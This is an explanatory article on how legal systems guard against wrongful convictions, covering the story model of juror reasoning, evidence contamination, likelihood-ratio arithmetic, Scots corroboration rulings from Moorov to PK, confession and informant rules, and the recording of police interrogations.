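# Legal safeguards against wrongful convictions built on a convincing story

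## How a convincing story leads to a conviction, and what a safeguard can change

A wrongful conviction happens when a court finds someone guilty of a crime that they did not commit or that nobody committed. Most legal systems have safeguards, which are rules meant to prevent wrongful convictions and bodies meant to undo them. Some are old, such as the Scots law requirement of corroboration, which allows a court to convict only if evidence from one source is supported by evidence from another. Others are recent, such as units inside prosecutors' offices that re-examine finished cases.

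The fact-finder is the jury, judge, or mixed panel of judges and lay members that decides what happened. The fact-finder did not see the crime and has to reconstruct it from testimony, documents and physical traces, usually by looking for the account that best explains them. This mostly works, but it goes wrong when the account is coherent for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. For example, a witness may have picked up a detail from the police and then repeated it in court as a memory.

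### From police inquiry to later review

Peter Sullivan's case in England went through every stage at which a safeguard can act. In August 1986 somebody killed Diane Sindall, a 21-year-old barmaid, as she walked home from work in Merseyside. Police arrested Sullivan about a month later. According to the Evidence-Based Justice Lab's *Peter Sullivan*, an entry in a University of Exeter collection of wrongful convictions, he first denied the attack, then signed a confession, then withdrew it.

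Most of the evidence weighed later in a case comes from the police investigation, so many safeguards apply at this stage. Officers can record the whole interrogation. They can also run lineups blind, meaning that the officer in charge does not know which person is the suspect. Laboratories can keep their examiners from learning what the police believe. Kassin et al. (2025), in a scientific review of research on confessions, recommend recording every suspect interview on video from start to finish and keeping news of a confession from lay witnesses and forensic examiners.

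At the charging stage, prosecutors decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. Disclosure rules require them to give the defence exculpatory evidence, meaning evidence that points to innocence or weakens the prosecution's case. Many cases end at this point because the defendant pleads guilty, so no judge or jury tests the evidence at trial. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) recounts that scores of people in Harris County, Texas, pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before the laboratory reported that the substances were not illegal drugs.

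Sullivan went to trial in 1987. The jury had the withdrawn confession, circumstantial evidence about his whereabouts, and a claim that a bite mark on the victim appeared to match his teeth. It convicted him, and he was sentenced to life. The German broadcaster DW notes that the bite-mark evidence has since lost its credibility. Safeguards at trial include corroboration rules, warnings from the judge about unreliable kinds of evidence, and the form of the trial itself.

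An appeal court normally asks whether something went wrong at the trial or whether new evidence undermines the verdict; it does not rehear the whole case. In 2019 Sullivan asked the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal, raising the police interviews, the bite mark and the supposed murder weapon, and the court refused. That left later review, which in England is carried out by the Criminal Cases Review Commission, a public body that can send a finished case back to the appeal court, a step known as a referral. Sullivan had applied to it in 2008 with questions about DNA, and it had declined to refer him. He applied again in 2021. The Commission's *CCRC response to Peter Sullivan judgment* (2025) describes how it then obtained a DNA profile from samples that investigators had taken in 1986, and the profile was not his. The court quashed the conviction in May 2025, after he had spent 38 years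 in prison. This last safeguard worked only because the samples had been collected at the first stage and kept.

### The story model

The story model, from the American psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, is the best-known explanation of why a jury would accept a case like this one. *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987) divides a juror's work into three parts.

First, jurors build a story. Trial evidence arrives out of order and incomplete, since each witness covers only a fragment and nobody can testify directly to what another person intended. Jurors organize the fragments using what they know about similar events and about how stories go: something sets events in motion, a person forms a goal and acts on it, and consequences follow. They use the same knowledge to infer any missing pieces. Next, they learn the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions, which list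 each verdict's requirements for identity, mental state, circumstances and actions. Finally, they look for the verdict that fits the story. If the story they accepted does not meet every requirement beyond a reasonable doubt, they should choose "not guilty".

A juror may construct several stories, and accepts the most coherent one. Coherence has three components: completeness (how fully the story has all its parts), consistency (freedom from contradiction), and plausibility (resemblance to events the juror knows of or can imagine). The juror's confidence in the verdict depends on all three, on how well the story fits the verdict, and on whether another coherent story competes with it.

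Some support came from interviews with people from real jury pools. Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, found that those who chose different verdicts had built different stories but did not differ systematically in how they understood the legal categories. In a later memory test, people tended to "recognise" sentences that fitted the story behind their own verdict, even when those sentences had not appeared in the trial. Neither result shows that the story caused the verdict, because a juror could choose a verdict on other grounds and then compose a story to justify it.

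The 1987 paper reports an experiment on this point. Pennington and Hastie took a real murder trial, *Commonwealth v. Johnson*, in which the defendant claimed self-defence, and condensed it to 100 sentences, 50 for each side. They played a recording to 130 college students, who then chose between murder and not guilty. Every student heard the same sentences, with the prosecution first, and only the order within each side varied. In "story order", the sentences followed the sequence of the original events. In "witness order", they followed the testimony at the real trial, which jumbled the chronology.

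When the prosecution's evidence came in story order and the defence's in witness order, 78% of students voted guilty. When the orders were reversed, 31% did, though both groups heard the same evidence. The rate was 59% when both sides had story order and 63% when neither did, so the advantage largely cancelled out when shared. The students also rated a side's case as stronger when it came in story order.

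Pennington and Hastie's participants were students who listened to a tape, roughly thirty per condition if the groups were of similar size, and reached their verdicts without deliberating as a jury. The effect could well be smaller in a real trial, where lawyers can use their opening and closing speeches to put events in order when witnesses describe them out of sequence. Order does not always matter, either. *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) describes a more recent experiment in which some participants read the evidence against the accused, "Hans H.", before anything else, while others read a balanced mixture. The first group leaned strongly toward guilt at the halfway mark, but this lean did not last once they had seen the rest. The two findings are compatible because the Hans H. study tested the benefit of going first, whereas Pennington and Hastie held that constant and varied how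 easily listeners could assemble a story.

Later research found that the story also changes how people judge the evidence. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked students to rate a set of arguments in isolation, then to decide a complex legal case that depended on those arguments, and then to rate the arguments again. The ratings had moved toward the side they chose. According to Simon et al. (2004), most of this shift happened before participants had committed to a verdict, so it was more than justification after the fact. In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon (2004) applied this to trials. As fact-finders use the facts to reach a conclusion, the emerging conclusion also changes how they see the facts, and they end up seeing more support for their decision than the evidence contained.

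Coherence is still a reasonable guide in general, since a true account of a crime should be coherent too. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) call coherence "value-neutral" because the same mental process gives sound conclusions from sound inputs and biased ones when an input is wrong or carries too much weight. They list convictions of innocent people among the results of this bias.

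### When the parts have influenced one another

Completeness, consistency and plausibility have one thing in common that matters a great deal for wrongful convictions. None of them depends on where the parts of the story came from. If a detective tells a witness what the suspect has confessed to, and the witness adjusts her memory to match, the story gains a part and loses a contradiction. It is now more coherent, though nobody has learned anything new about the crime. This passing of information from investigators or other witnesses into evidence that people later treat as separate is contamination. (The Dutch theory of anchored narratives starts from a similar worry, that a good story still needs fastening to something outside itself.)

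One piece of evidence can easily contaminate another. *On the Presumption of Evidentiary Independence* reports an experiment in which people watched a staged theft and then viewed a lineup that did not include the thief. Two days later, the researchers told them that a particular lineup member had confessed. Of those who had picked somebody else, 61% changed their identification, and half of those who had picked nobody then chose the supposed confessor. In court, such a witness would have seemed to corroborate the confession.

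The Association for Psychological Science's *False Confessions May Lead to More Errors in Evidence, a Study Shows* describes a similar real case, in which officials explained away or dismissed the evidence that contradicted a confession. A man with a low IQ confessed to a murder. His blood type did not match the semen from the scene, but the forensic examiner falsely testified that blood types can change as a sample decays. Two witnesses told police they had seen the victim alive after the time the man gave for the killing. The police sent them home, saying they "must have seen a ghost". The man served 16 years before DNA cleared him.

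A measure from statistics shows how much this costs. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the number of times more probable that evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if the suspect is innocent:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | guilty) ÷ P(evidence | innocent)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of witness picks out a guilty suspect 60 times in 100 and an innocent one 15 times in 100. Being picked out is then 60 ÷ 15 = 4 times as likely for a guilty suspect as for an innocent one. Multiplying the odds of guilt before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it, so even odds become 4 to 1. A second, equally reliable witness whose errors are independent of the first's multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1. But if the second witness just copies the first, then once the first has chosen, the second's choice is equally likely whether the suspect is guilty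 or innocent. Her ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A fact-finder who treats the two witnesses as independent will put the chance of innocence at 1 in 17 when it is 1 in 5.

### Discrimination and caution

A safeguard can help an innocent suspect in two ways. It can improve discrimination, which is how well a procedure separates guilty people from innocent ones, or it can raise caution, which is the amount of evidence needed for a procedure to count against the suspect. Raising caution protects guilty people as well as innocent ones.

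The table uses invented figures for 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects. "Accused" means that the result of a procedure, such as a lineup, counts against the suspect.

| Procedure | Guilty suspects accused | Innocent suspects accused | Likelihood ratio of an accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting procedure | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| More caution, same discrimination | 66 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Better discrimination | 80 | 10 | 8 |

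The 66 in the second row comes from a standard model in which the strength of evidence follows bell curves of equal width in the two groups and only the cut-off moves. Plotting correct against false accusations for every possible cut-off gives an ROC curve. Both changes halve the number of innocent people accused, but the cautious procedure also misses 14 more guilty suspects, while the better one misses no more than before.

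Comparing the two reforms requires both of the middle columns. The reforms look equal in the innocent column alone. The likelihood ratio alone is also misleading, because it rises from 4 to 6.6 under the cautious procedure even though that procedure only demands more and is no better at telling guilty from innocent.

Raising the standard of proof is the most obvious way for a court to be more cautious. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports an experiment in which changing the standard altered how many participants favoured each verdict, but participants still shifted their ratings of the evidence toward the verdict they preferred. This suggests that a stricter standard reduces convictions without correcting the distorted view of the evidence behind them. Keeping a witness from hearing about a confession protects the evidence itself, so it can in principle help a court tell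 guilty defendants from innocent ones.

### What studies of safeguards can and cannot show

Laboratory experiments are the only studies that can fill in both columns directly, because the researchers staged the crime and know who did it. But they are less realistic than actual cases, since a witness to a staged theft has little to fear and sends nobody to prison. They also cannot measure what proportion of real suspects are innocent. Many mock-jury experiments have no known correct verdict either. The Johnson trial has none, so the gap between 78% and 31% shows that order can change verdicts but not which figure is closer to the right one. Such experiments can still test whether a safeguard works as intended. *Diverging Decisions*, a 2025 comparison of verdict procedures, cites research in which mock jurors interpreted new evidence to fit their existing beliefs even after being warned not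 to.

Police field studies involve real witnesses and real stakes, but researchers seldom know which suspects are guilty. The only lineup mistake they can be sure of is a witness picking a filler, a person the police know is innocent of the crime. If witnesses pick the suspect less often under a new procedure, they may be picking fewer innocent suspects, fewer guilty ones, or both.

Audits of institutions such as review commissions can count applications, delays and referrals, but the wrongful convictions that an institution failed to recognize are much harder to count. The refusal of Sullivan's 2008 application was recognized as a mistake only when a later application succeeded. Similarly, in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the prosecutors' conviction integrity unit reviewed and rejected the claim of Kevin Jackson, who had gone to prison for murder on the word of witnesses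 who later recanted. CBS News' *Wrongfully convicted Chicago man realizes dream now that he's freed from prison* reports that his lawyers then pushed the same office into a full reinvestigation, whose 76-page report discredited the conviction. It also matters who does the counting, because an agency's account of its own work, such as the North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), is useful but is not an outside check.

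Unlike the other sources, exoneration records cover real cases in which the truth seems to have come out, but they include only the errors that somebody found. An exoneration is the official clearing of a convicted person after new evidence of innocence. The National Registry of Exonerations, run by three American universities, has collected such cases in the United States back to 1989. Finding errors takes work, and some cases get more of it than others. Innocence organisations or conviction integrity units took part in 93 of the 147 exonerations that the Registry first reported for 2024. Murder accounts for 39% of all the Registry's cases, which probably reflects where lawyers and investigators spend years of work more than where courts err most. The main database also leaves out mass exonerations, including more than 32,000 Massachusetts drug convictions that were thrown out after laboratory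 scandals, according to Prison Legal News. Some of the included cases may be open to dispute. The Chicago Crusader's *Cook County State's Attorney denying more certificates of innocence than her predecessor* reports that prosecutors there argue that a person whose conviction was overturned is not necessarily innocent.

The Registry's percentages cover only known exonerations. Mistaken identifications contributed to 26% of those in 2024, but the share among all wrongful convictions may differ, and the figure doesn't measure how often witnesses are wrong. The Registry's data can't give a likelihood ratio either, because that also requires data on guilty people. Levy's *April 14* (2026), a blog post that reproduces parts of the Registry's next annual report, shows false or misleading forensic evidence rising from 29% of exonerations in 2024 to 40% in 2025, although the count of such cases fell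 from 44 to 39. The share rose because total exonerations dropped from 158 to 97. The 2025 total will grow as the Registry learns of more cases.

Exoneration counts are a poor measure of how well safeguards work. Cook County leads the United States in exonerations, partly because it has an active conviction integrity unit, according to a Registry finding cited by CBS News. A county may have few exonerations because it has good lineups and honest laboratories, or because nobody is reviewing its convictions.

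## Corroboration and the independence of sources

Corroboration, the support that one source gives another, is easily confused with consistency and repetition. A witness can be consistent alone, by telling the police, the prosecutor and the jury the same thing. If a shopkeeper tells his neighbour that a certain man robbed him, and the neighbour repeats this in court, the court has heard two witnesses but has only one source for the robbery. The neighbour can prove that the shopkeeper made the accusation, and when, but she can't add anything about who took the money.

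A second source adds little unless it is independent of the first, meaning that, whether or not the defendant is guilty, an error in one source does not make the same error in the other more likely. Courts have found it much easier to count sources than to check whether they are independent.

### How much a second witness adds

The witnesses in the earlier example pick out a guilty suspect 60 times in 100 and an innocent one 15 times, so one accusation multiplies the odds of guilt by 4. If the other evidence puts those odds at 1 to 4, a 20% chance, the accusation raises them to 1 to 1. A second witness who judges for herself multiplies the odds by 4 again, but one who only repeats the first adds nothing.

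Many real witnesses are only partly independent. They saw something themselves, but they also talked to the other witness before giving a statement. Suppose the second witness repeats the first one's account with probability *c* and otherwise makes up her own mind. If the first witness accuses the suspect, the chance that the second does too is *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.60 if he is guilty and *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.15 if he is innocent.

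| Chance that the second witness copies | She accuses a guilty suspect | She accuses an innocent suspect | Likelihood ratio of her accusation | Chance of guilt after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 1 in 4 | 70% | 36% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 58% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Certain | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

A one-in-four chance of copying cuts her likelihood ratio by half. It also makes agreement more common, because she now joins in accusing an innocent suspect 36 times in 100 instead of 15. Contamination therefore produces more cases that satisfy a two-witness rule but makes each of them weaker. The fact-finder hears two people agree and can't observe *c*, the chance of copying.

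### The Scots rule

In *Reference by His Majesty's Advocate against CLB* (2023), seven judges of the High Court of Justiciary, Scotland's highest criminal court, traced the Scots corroboration requirement to biblical, Roman and church law. After the Church turned against trial by ordeal in 1215, courts across mainland Europe came to require either a confession or two witnesses, and Scotland adopted this requirement while keeping its juries. The judges noted that the ancient rule concerned the number of witnesses and did not address facts or sources.

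David Hume, a jurist and nephew of the philosopher of the same name, gave the classic statement of the corroboration rule around 1800. He held that no court may convict on one person's word, even if the offence is trivial and the witness highly respected. He acknowledged that this caution would let guilty people escape, but thought that better than the risk of relying on one witness.

Hume did not require a second eyewitness. If one man swore that he saw the accused stab the victim, and others testified that the accused fled with blood on his clothes and the weapon on him, Hume thought their testimony as good as a second eyewitness's or better. He also thought a case could rest on circumstances alone, with one witness for each, because their "aptitude and coherence" would confirm the story. William Dickson, who wrote the leading nineteenth-century treatise on Scots evidence, also relied on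 the "mutual interlacing" of circumstances.

Hume's reasoning treats coherence as a form of proof, and coherence also persuades jurors in Pennington and Hastie's story model. His reasoning is sound in the stabbing example because blood on a coat does not depend on what the eyewitness thinks he saw. It would fail if the same detective found the knife, wrote down the confession and told the eyewitness about both.

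John Burnett wrote in a treatise published in 1811 that supporting circumstances had to be "extrinsic of the witness". Proof that a witness had told someone else soon after the event and had kept to his story since could make him more credible, but the fact still depended on his word.

A Scottish trial requires corroboration that the crime was committed and that the accused committed it. For more than a century, judges disagreed about whether each element of the crime needs corroboration as well. In 1893 Lord Justice Clerk Macdonald held that one witness could prove any single fact, though not the whole case, but in 1910 he required corroboration for every crucial fact. *Smith v Lees* (1997) applied the stricter view to sexual offences. Under that ruling, evidence from another person who saw the complainer (the alleged victim) in distress soon afterwards could corroborate her lack of consent,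 but not her account of what the accused had done.

### Several complainers, and details only the culprit knows

Sexual offences seldom have eyewitnesses other than the complainant, so a strict corroboration rule would block many prosecutions. In *Moorov v HM Advocate* (1930), a series of women accused Samuel Moorov, a Glasgow draper who had employed them, of assault. For many of the incidents, the only witness was the woman herself. The court held that witnesses to separate offences can corroborate one another if the offences are so close in time, character and circumstances that they form a single course of conduct.

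Courts still disagree about how closely related separate allegations must be to corroborate each other. Scottish Legal News' *Evidence of non-penetrative sexual assault capable of providing 'mutual corroboration' of rape* describes an appeal, *Jamal v HM Advocate*, in which the judges let one complainer's account of a lesser sexual assault support another's account of rape, because the jury was entitled to find enough similarity. Rape Crisis Scotland's *The Jamal decision* describes a 2017 case, *Reilly*, in which prosecutors tried to link physical and sexual assaults as one campaign of domestic abuse. The court rejected the link, partly because of the time between the allegations.

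The doctrine works by ruling out coincidence. One person might wrongly accuse a man, but several people who have had no contact with one another are unlikely to wrongly accuse him of the same unusual behaviour. If they have had contact, or if an officer took one woman's account and then put its details to the next, the resemblance is much less surprising. Closeness in time and place helps to show a course of conduct, but it also gives the complainers more chance to influence one another. A jury therefore has to ask separately how each account came about, because it can't tell this from their similarity.

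Confessions are a second hard case. Peter Manuel, tried in Glasgow in 1958 for a series of murders, had confessed to killing Isabelle Cooke, a 17-year-old who had disappeared, and had led police to the field where he had buried her. In *Manuel v HM Advocate* the appeal court accepted that a confession's own contents can corroborate it if they reveal something that only the culprit would be likely to know and other evidence confirms it. Scots lawyers call this special knowledge. In Manuel's case the body served as the second source. The police did not know where it was, so they could not have told him, and an innocent man would have had almost no chance of naming the right spot.

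Now suppose that the police had already found the body and that an officer had mentioned the field during questioning. An innocent suspect could then have repeated the detail as easily as a guilty one, so its likelihood ratio would drop to about 1, but the written confession might read the same. The American law professor Brandon Garrett studied 40 people who had confessed and whom DNA later cleared, and found that nearly all the confessions he could examine contained specific, accurate details of the crime. Special knowledge is therefore convincing when the police learn the fact from the suspect and then confirm it. If they already knew it, somebody has to show that they did not supply it, which a complete recording of the questioning can do.

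### A complainer's own words

The *CLB* case began in a block of flats in Inverness in March 2019. A woman testified that a neighbour had raped her in his flat while her boyfriend was away for about 15 minutes. The boyfriend said the neighbour had opened the door apparently naked, and the woman had come out soon afterwards, screaming that the neighbour had raped her. Another witness saw her on the stairs, pointing up at the neighbour's door. The neighbour told police there had been no sexual contact.

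Following *Smith v Lees*, the judge told the jurors that the woman's distress could corroborate her lack of consent but could not, by itself, corroborate penetration. Her words to the others could not corroborate any of her testimony. The jury returned a majority verdict of "not proven", a third Scottish verdict that acquitted the accused just as "not guilty" did.

The Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor, then asked the appeal court to rule on a point of law, under a procedure that leaves the acquittal in place. All seven judges agreed to overrule *Smith v Lees*. According to the Judiciary of Scotland's summary, *Lord Advocate's Reference No. 1 of 2023* (2023), the prosecution must corroborate the case as a whole but need not corroborate penetration separately. Distress that another person observes can corroborate the complainer's entire account, and so can what she says while distressed.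 The judges thought the older rulings had departed from Hume and his successors and had made the law needlessly hard for jurors to follow.

Rape Crisis Scotland's *Judgment from the High Court of Justiciary Appeal Court* sets out the court's position that a complainer's distress and words are "real evidence" when another witness describes them, and that neither comes from the same source as the complainer's testimony.

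That left early statements made without distress. The High Court of Justiciary's *References by His Majesty's Advocate against PG and JM* (2024) arose from two more acquittals. In PG's trial, a man testified that a babysitter had abused him in 1990, when he was six or seven. His mother and stepfather remembered him telling them about it in a matter-of-fact way. In JM's trial, a woman said a man had raped her in Princes Street Gardens in Edinburgh. Two passers-by had found her at a bus stop, muddy, shoeless and crying hysterically, and she had told them she had been raped. Both trial judges refused to let the jury use the early statement as corroboration, and both juries returned not proven verdicts.

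Scottish Legal News' *Solicitors concerned at ruling on corroboration* (2024) reports that the judges who heard the references ruled by eight to one that a statement can be a second source of evidence, both that the crime happened and that the accused was responsible, if it was made during or shortly after the crime, while the victim was still suffering its effects. The statement no longer needs to be accompanied by visible distress.

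Lord Carloway, who gave the leading opinion, relied mainly on history. Dickson had called such statements "natural outpourings of feelings" and said that they corroborate the injured person's evidence. In an 1836 rape trial, the judge told jurors that what the woman had told a friend two days after the attack was among the things that corroborated her story. In *McCrindle v MacMillan* (1930), a girl of 13 told her parents within minutes who had indecently assaulted her, and the court treated her words as corroborating the man's identity. On this reading, the law went wrong in *Morton v HM Advocate* (1938), where the court remarked that an early complaint shows only that the complainer has been consistent. Burnett's requirement that corroboration come from outside the witness was harder to reconcile with this reading, but Lord Carloway took him to be writing about witnesses in general, whereas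 the exception concerns the injured party.

Defence counsel called *McCrindle* an outlier and argued that early statements should not corroborate identity, because mistaken identification is a notorious source of wrongful convictions. Lady Paton, the only dissenter, agreed that identity is different. The Courier's *Judges agree rape corroboration changes* quotes her view that evidence of identity from independent sources "extrinsic to the complainer" is "a salutary safeguard". Grant Barclay's *Corroboration case is Lord Carloway's magnum opus* reports the majority's reply that Scots law already allowed words spoken as part of the event to prove everything in them, including who did it. The majority therefore saw no reason to separate the identification from the rest of a statement made just after the event. Barclay admits that he at first found it difficult to see the complainer's own statement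 as an extrinsic source.

An early statement is sometimes a second source, although everything in it comes from the complainer. If she is lying or mistaken on the night, she will probably say the same wrong thing in court. But unlike her testimony, a passer-by who heard her can prove what she said before she had time to reflect, before any police interview, and often years before the trial. The likelihood ratio shows when an early statement counts as a second source.

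Suppose that true complainers and people whose false account already exists on the night are equally likely to tell somebody straight away. People whose false account develops later, through suggestion or a change of mind, cannot have told anybody that night. If *e* is the share of false accounts that already existed on the night, an early statement multiplies the odds that the account is true by 1 ÷ *e*. This ratio is 2 if half of false accounts develop later, and 10 if nine in ten do. If none do, it is 1, and the early statement adds nothing to the testimony.

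This is why Lady Paton's objection has force. A witness who misidentifies a stranger often makes the mistake at the moment of seeing him, so *e* is close to 1 and repeating the mistake to a passer-by does not check it. *McCrindle* was different because the girl already knew the man. An early statement also can't help with identity if it does not describe the attacker. In *Morton* the complainer picked out a stranger at an identification parade, a neighbour who had seen the attack could not identify him, and the complainer's early account does not seem to have described him. Lord Carloway thought the court was right to quash the conviction, even though its remarks on early statements were wrong.

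These rulings decide only what may go to a jury. The judge decides whether there is evidence capable of supporting the complainer's account, and the jury decides whether it believes that evidence and whether the whole case leaves a reasonable doubt. Relaxing the corroboration requirement doesn't force any juror to convict, but it sends more cases to juries, where, as the previous section described, a coherent account can make weak support look stronger than it is.

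The latest ruling makes corroboration even easier to establish. A jury in Dundee convicted PK of ten charges, including eight of rape and sexual assault involving two women. According to the High Court of Justiciary's *His Majesty's Advocate against PK* (2026), scientists had found his sperm cells on swabs taken from one of the women shortly after two of the alleged rapes. He said she had consented whenever they had sex. The Lord Advocate asked whether proof of intercourse can corroborate an account of rape, even though, taken alone, it is equally consistent with consensual sex.

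The court held that it can, according to Roddy Dunlop in *The death of corroboration*, published three days after the judgment of 25 September. Dunlop heads Scotland's association of advocates and represented the accused in *CLB*. He considers the rule effectively dead for sexual offences, because DNA will satisfy it in practically every case where scientists recover some, even without independent evidence about consent.

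He was on the losing side of the 2023 ruling, but the arithmetic supports him on the narrow point. Once an accused man accepts that intercourse took place, finding his DNA is about as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty, so its likelihood ratio on the disputed question is near 1. The same result would have been strong evidence against the man in *CLB*, who denied all sexual contact. Even when the accused admits intercourse, DNA excludes a false accusation in which no intercourse happened. But it does not protect a man whom a jury wrongly disbelieves about consent, which is the error most at issue in a case like PK's.

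### The attempt to abolish the rule

Lord Carloway had once gone further and recommended abolishing the requirement altogether, in a report of 2011. The UK Supreme Court had ruled the year before, in *Cadder v HM Advocate*, that Scottish police could not question suspects without offering them access to a lawyer, and the Scottish government asked him to review the law that this unsettled. He argued that the corroboration requirement makes courts consider the quantity of evidence when they should consider its quality, and that it denies justice to victims whose evidence is convincing but uncorroborated.

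His review drew on research into 458 serious cases that prosecutors had dropped in 2010 for lack of evidence. When prosecutors reassessed them as if the rule did not exist, they judged that 268, about 59%, would have had a reasonable prospect of conviction. The rule therefore stops many prosecutions, but weighing the reform also requires knowing how many of the 268 suspects were innocent. The files could not reveal that, and the prosecutors' judgments don't settle it, because the prosecutors were predicting what a jury would believe.

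Nearly all of Scotland's other senior judges opposed abolition, as did the main bodies representing lawyers. One strong objection was that the rest of the system had developed around the rule. For example, a Scottish jury could convict by eight votes to seven. Defence counsel in the 2024 references pointed out that a Scottish trial judge also has no power to direct an acquittal because a guilty verdict would be unreasonable. Without corroboration, an accused person might have less protection than in England, which has no general corroboration rule but requires jurors to be nearly unanimous.

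In 2013 the government included abolition of the corroboration rule in a bill, then asked Lord Bonomy, a retired judge, what safeguards would have to replace it. His group reported in 2015, and the government dropped abolition within days. The group's recommendations included keeping corroboration for confessions and for hearsay, where a witness reports what somebody else said. The group's academic advisers had warned that eyewitness identification carries a high risk of wrongful conviction, and defence counsel quoted that warning to the court in 2024. The 2024 ruling went in a different direction from Lord Bonomy, since it lets one kind of hearsay supply the corroboration.

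For trials that began on or after 1 January 2026, the Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025 removed the not proven verdict and raised the majority needed for a guilty verdict from eight of 15 jurors to ten. Conviction still requires corroboration, as defined by the rulings of 2023, 2024 and 2026.

The higher majority does not replace what the rulings removed. Requiring ten votes makes the jury more cautious about everything it hears, but all ten jurors may believe the same contaminated account. Requiring independent evidence can address that problem, if the evidence really is independent.

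### Rules for confessions and informants

Dutch law has a rule much like the Scottish one. Under article 342 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a judge may not convict on the statement of one witness alone, and another provision bars conviction on the accused's own statement alone. The Dutch Supreme Court applies the one-witness rule to the charge as a whole, so other evidence must give the witness's statement enough support but need not confirm every part of it. Dutch judges must therefore decide how closely the supporting evidence has to relate to the point in dispute, a question that also divided the Scottish courts.

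Courts in the United States generally allow conviction on the testimony of one believable witness, but they require corroboration for some kinds of evidence that have proved unreliable. The oldest of these exceptions concerns confessions and is usually illustrated by an English case. In 1660 William Harrison vanished from the town of Chipping Campden, and his servant, John Perry, said that he, his mother and his brother had killed Harrison. All three were hanged, and Harrison came home about two years later.

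The corpus delicti rule (Latin for "body of the crime") is meant to prevent this. Before a court can convict on a confession, the prosecution must offer some other evidence that the crime took place. The rule would have saved the Perrys, because nobody had found a body. It doesn't protect an innocent person who confesses to a real crime. Peter Sullivan's confession would easily have met the requirement, since Diane Sindall's murder was not in doubt. The rule can also prevent convictions based on true confessions to crimes that leave little trace, such as the smothering of a baby.

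Federal courts and some states use a trustworthiness test instead. In *Opper v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court required substantial independent evidence tending to show that the confession was reliable. This test is better suited to the problem because it applies to confessions to real crimes. But judges often assess trustworthiness by how well the confession matches the known facts, and leaked details improve that match. Like the special knowledge doctrine, the test depends on how much the court knows about where the suspect got his facts.

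Little research has tried to measure whether these rules stop false confessions. Corey Ayling's "Corroborating Confessions" (*Wisconsin Law Review*, 1984) is the usual reference, and Ayling doubted that the rules gave much protection. Later evidence supports that doubt. Of the 125 proven false confessions that Steven Drizin and Richard Leo collected in 2004, about four in five were to murder. Some of those murders had not happened, but most such cases begin with a body, which satisfies the corpus delicti rule.

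Jailhouse informants, prisoners who claim that the accused confessed to them in custody, are especially hard to treat as independent sources. They often hope for a lighter sentence, and they can pick up details from newspapers, from court papers the accused keeps in his cell, or from one another. Since 2009, Texas law has barred conviction on an informant's testimony unless other evidence tends to connect the accused with the offence. That evidence must do more than show that somebody committed the crime, so the rule avoids the main weakness of corpus delicti. Many American states apply a similar rule to accomplices, who can describe a crime accurately because they took part in it and can gain by changing only their partner's name.

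Since 2012, California has barred courts from convicting on an in-custody informant's uncorroborated testimony. A second such informant counts as corroboration only if the side calling him shows that the two have not communicated about the subject of their testimony. In the terms of the earlier table, the prosecution must prove that *c* is low before it may add the second witness to the first. This condition is much more demanding than the one the *Moorov* doctrine sets for separate complainers, perhaps because informants have more to gain from a false story and live alongside one another.

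Illinois requires a judge to assess the reliability of some informants' testimony before a jury hears it. The state introduced these hearings in 2003 for cases in which prosecutors sought the death penalty, after a run of exonerations from its death row. It abolished the death penalty in 2011, which left almost no cases for the hearings to cover, and from 2019 extended them to murder and certain other serious crimes. The prosecution must disclose the informant's criminal record, any deal or promise, the time and place of the alleged confession, and other cases in which the informant has testified. Unless the defence waives the hearing, the prosecution must then show that the testimony is more likely reliable than not. If it fails to do so, the judge excludes the testimony.

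A corroboration rule can let an unreliable informant testify as long as other evidence points to the accused, and his detailed story may then make that evidence look stronger. A pretrial reliability hearing can exclude his testimony altogether. But the judge relies on what the prosecution has disclosed, so an unrecorded promise to the informant, or a detail a detective accidentally gave him, can go unnoticed at the hearing as easily as at trial.

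## Recording police interrogations

A signed confession doesn't show whether a detective accidentally revealed a detail during questioning. An officer usually writes the statement at the end of a session that may have lasted hours, and the suspect signs it. The statement contains the account they arrived at, while a full recording also preserves who mentioned each fact first, which wrong answers the suspect gave, and what the officer said to get him talking.

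Suppose somebody killed a night watchman with a desk lamp and threw the lamp into a canal, and the police have kept both facts from the press. A suspect signs a statement saying he hit the watchman with the lamp and threw it into the canal. To a jury, or to a court applying the Scots doctrine of special knowledge, he seems to know what only the killer could know.

Suppose the interrogation was recorded. In the fourth hour, the officer asks what he used, and the suspect says a hammer. The officer replies that there was no hammer and tells him to think about what people keep on a desk. The suspect suggests a paperweight. The officer remarks that it was dark in there, and the suspect says it was a lamp. When the officer asks where he put it, he says in a bin. The officer mentions that divers went out that morning, and the suspect changes his answer to the canal. The officer may honestly believe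 he has watched a guilty man gradually reveal the truth.

Invented numbers can illustrate the value of a recording. Suppose 80 in 100 guilty suspects who confess would name the lamp and the canal unprompted, and 1 in 100 innocent ones would name both by luck. The likelihood ratio is then 80. Once the officer has supplied both answers, it drops to about 1, as it would have in Manuel's case if police had named the field. The suspect's wrong guess of a hammer, which the signed statement omits, is also evidence. Suppose 10 in 100 guilty suspects would start with the wrong weapon, since some people lie even while confessing, and 90 in 100 innocent ones would. An innocent suspect is then nine times as likely as a guilty one to start with a wrong guess.

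Officers can give a suspect details of the crime without realizing it. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) describes how James Trainum, a retired detective, took a confession from a woman whom the authorities later cleared. At the time, he was too sure of her guilt to notice that he was showing her evidence and giving her details that she then put into her confession. He discovered this years later, when he watched the recording.

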